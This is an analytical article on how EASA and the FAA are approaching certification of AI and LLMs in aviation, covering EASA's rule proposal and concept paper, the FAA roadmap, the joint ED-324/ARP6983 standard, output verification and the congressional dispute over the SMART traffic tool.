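EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover AI at levels 1 and 2 that learns from labelled examples (supervised learning) or finds patterns in unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). EASA will extend the framework to generative AI later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, which reproduces the agency's announcement.

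The explicit exclusion of generative AI means a company cannot claim that its LLM is covered on the grounds that much of the model's training consists of predicting the next token in unlabelled text. EASA also classifies LLMs differently from most AI researchers, who would call them deep learning. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, place them under "hybrid AI", which combines machine learning with explicit logic or stored knowledge. Hybrid systems are also on EASA's list to address later.

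The proposal still shows what EASA is likely to want. The agency told Halldale that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be. It would not allow a safety-related system to keep learning while in operation. Developers would have to train each new version separately and introduce it through a controlled, documented change, which they could not do if a supplier updated its model without telling them.

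Ryan reports that comments on the proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal, which will connect the general framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation, was originally due in 2026 but had not appeared by September either. In early December, the top entries on EASA's consultation list concerned fire-resistant materials and large airplanes.

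The delay matters because the EU's AI Act applies to aircraft mainly through aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA's proposal is meant to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into aviation requirements. The Act's protections then depend on how quickly and how well regulators write those requirements, as they would for medical devices under the European Commission's similar proposal. EASA plans to start with the areas that Article 108 identifies and also to cover others, such as airports.

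### What the concept paper adds

EASA's concept paper on AI is separate from the rule proposal and isn't binding. It shows companies what EASA may expect, and EASA can refer to it when setting conditions for a particular product. The agency published Proposed Issue 03 of the paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. In its announcement, EASA (2026) said the new issue covers level 3 and adds techniques including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward.

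The announcement doesn't mention LLMs. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the 239-page paper does cover them, and it leaves open the use of off-the-shelf models under "strict criticality limits" if their performance is carefully evaluated. The post doesn't specify those limits, so a manufacturer couldn't use it to decide whether an LLM might be acceptable at level C, at level D or only below both.

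Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications with no AI components at development assurance levels A or B, the two strictest. This limit applies to machine learning in general, and EASA would probably not be more lenient with a general-purpose model whose training history is unknown than with a small network that its maker trained from scratch.

The blog post also describes a proposal that would let EASA lower the required assurance level by one step for AI that makes flying safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or go below a set minimum. Companies would have a strong incentive to claim it, since for conventional software, a step from level C to level D removes more than half of the DO-178C objectives.

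It would be difficult to prove that a cockpit assistant makes flying safer. Accidents are too rare to compare in a trial, so the maker would have to measure something else. It could measure how quickly crews decide where to divert, but a faster decision can be a worse one. The evidence would be more convincing if instructors judged the decisions without knowing which crews had used the assistant, and if some of the assistant's advice was deliberately wrong.

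EASA's paper would also let companies gather evidence from "shadow operations", the equivalent of shadow deployment in health care. This method suits the notice assistant, which could summarise every briefing for three months while dispatchers worked from the originals. Experts could then check the summaries for omissions. The trial would show how often the assistant leaves something out, but not whether a dispatcher who relied on it would notice.

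### Tools on the ground

Many LLMs in aviation will help maintenance companies find faults or manufacturers prepare documents, without ever being part of an aircraft. An authority has to approve many of these organisations before they can do such work, and EASA is developing guidance on the AI tools they use.

Qualification is formal evidence that users can rely on a tool for a particular task. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its output. If a safety-related task relies on unverified output, the company should qualify the tool, more rigorously where the risk is higher. This is a principle, not yet a detailed rule.

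The principle is sensible, and it would cover the airline dispatcher who uses an ordinary AI office assistant for flight briefings. Whether the dispatcher relies on the summary would matter more than what the seller intended.

Fully verifying an LLM's output means checking for omissions as well as errors. Suppose an LLM extracts 200 certification requirements from a 300-page standard. At two minutes each, an engineer can compare all 200 with the source in less than seven hours. This check finds requirements that the model misquoted or invented, but not those it missed. To find those, the engineer has to read the whole standard, which would take another 15 hours at three minutes a page. Many companies would be tempted to stop after the first check and call the output verified.

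Verification takes much less work for some other tasks. If an LLM copies part numbers from scanned forms into a database, software can compare each one with the manufacturer's list and with the parts recorded for that aircraft. This check misses an error that produces another valid number for the same aircraft, but such cases are few enough that a person can review the forms where a mistake would matter most.

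The check also has to be independent, so a second LLM built on the same foundation model would be a poor choice. An inspector following the current manual can verify the repair but not necessarily the assistant's diagnosis, because a mechanic can correctly replace a valve that wasn't causing the problem.

A company that can't fully verify an LLM's output would have to qualify the tool, and would again face the problems of unknown training data and supplier updates. EASA's principle is therefore most useful for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and least useful for long summaries, where companies hope to save the most reading.

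### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA set out its position in a 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the agency wants to use existing aviation rules wherever they work, begin with low-risk uses and rely on standards that industry helps to write. It also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, and keeps responsibility with the people who design and develop the system.

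The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change during use. The first approvals will be for learned systems. An LLM with fixed weights would seem to qualify, but some products built on LLMs save notes from earlier conversations and use them in later ones. A cockpit assistant that did this could give different advice from one flight to the next, even if its weights stayed the same.

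When existing rules don't cover how to assess something new, the FAA and the applicant can agree on a method in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace did this for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company chose this function partly because the stakes were low. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, and the software is level D.

Collins described the network's design, the conditions in which it would work, its training data and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how such evidence can meet the rules. The agency made no allowance for the network being only one part of a larger program. This account comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer works for Collins.

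The case is a useful precedent for small networks but a weak one for LLMs. Collins' network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power. Testers can use an algorithm like that to calculate the expected answer for as many flights as they like, but no algorithm produces the correct summary of 40 notices for them to compare with an LLM's.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also said it wants to know how closely a finished model's outputs match the expected ones, how large the error will be in use and with what confidence, and how much a small change in the input alters the output. It wants to know whether the data covers all valid inputs and how the model behaves outside its operational design domain.

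These measures could work for the logbook tool. If a mechanic writes "valve leaks" instead of "leaking valve", the tool should still choose the same chapter, and a tester can count how often it does. The measures are much harder to apply to free text. Two summaries can be equally good even if every sentence differs, and adding or dropping the word "not" can make a summary dangerous. A developer would first have to define something to count, such as the closures that every summary must include.

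The FAA's emphasis on the finished model could help companies that build on someone else's LLM, because they can test a model even if they can't document its training. But they would still struggle to show that their data covers all valid inputs when the input is ordinary language.

### A joint standard for levels C and D

Conventional software has one main standard that both regulators accept. EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are trying to produce an equivalent for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their joint working group began by publishing a list of concerns in 2021. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the standard in mid-2026, but by June publication was planned for the end of the year, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical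 systems.

The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the group hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. It adds a process for data, training and model testing between system design and the existing software standard. That standard will still apply to the code that runs the model.

The standard treats the model and the software that processes its inputs and outputs as one unit. It would be good to treat LLMs the same way. For an assistant that summarizes notices, the unit would include its instructions, its document search and any filter on its answers, since changing any of them can change the summary.

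Both regulators take part in the work on the standard. EASA needs it in time for its own rules and wants it to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft. The FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on evaluating the finished model.

The FAA's concern seems justified for LLMs, because a well-documented training process doesn't show that a model will mention every closed runway. EASA's approach is also useful, because a developer who knows that the training data contained almost no notices about a certain kind of airport can tell testers where to look for errors. A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets will probably need both kinds of evidence, at least until the regulators agree to accept each other's findings.

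### SMART and the question of hallucination

The most prominent recent argument about AI in US aviation has been over SMART, a traffic management tool that the FAA is introducing in control towers and in the centres where airlines run their networks. The contract is worth $875 million, and validation starts in autumn 2026.

On 13 October 2026, a group of 23 Democratic members of the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review SMART, the FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool, and the FAA's plan for deploying it. In a letter quoted in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026), they said they were worried about SMART's reliability, interference with the decisions of experienced controllers, and the tool's potential to "hallucinate safety-critical information".

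The word "hallucinate" suggests a language model, but the quoted passages don't identify one. Johnsson's publication, The Air Current, has described SMART as a predictive traffic management system. Such a system might forecast how many aircraft will enter a block of airspace in the next hour. It could also include an LLM, for instance to explain the forecasts in words, but an "AI-driven" system doesn't necessarily include one.

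If SMART only predicts traffic, it can't invent a sentence about a closed runway, but it can still be wrong, and a precise-looking number can mislead people as easily as a fluent paragraph. Suppose it forecasts 19 aircraft in airspace that can safely handle 20, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three. The chance that more than 20 will arrive is about 31 percent, but a controller who sees only the forecast of 19 may think there is room.

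The lawmakers' other two concerns therefore apply with or without a language model. A forecast may be least reliable when it matters most, such as when a storm closes several routes at once. Controllers may also trust the forecast too much, or waste time disputing it. If SMART does contain an LLM, the FAA would need to test the written explanations separately, because an accurate forecast could come with an explanation that names the wrong airport.

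Traffic forecasts are easier to check than most LLM output because they can soon be compared with the actual traffic. But once people act on a forecast, it becomes harder to score. If SMART predicts congestion and the FAA delays ten flights in response, the congestion may never happen, and nobody can tell whether the warning was right. The FAA could avoid this by first running SMART without showing its forecasts to traffic managers. It would then need a second trial to find out whether they make better decisions with the tool.

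An outside review would also be valuable because the FAA both runs the country's air traffic control and regulates its safety. A manufacturer that wants to install AI in an airplane has to convince a separate organisation that the evidence is good enough, whereas with SMART the FAA is judging a tool it bought for itself.
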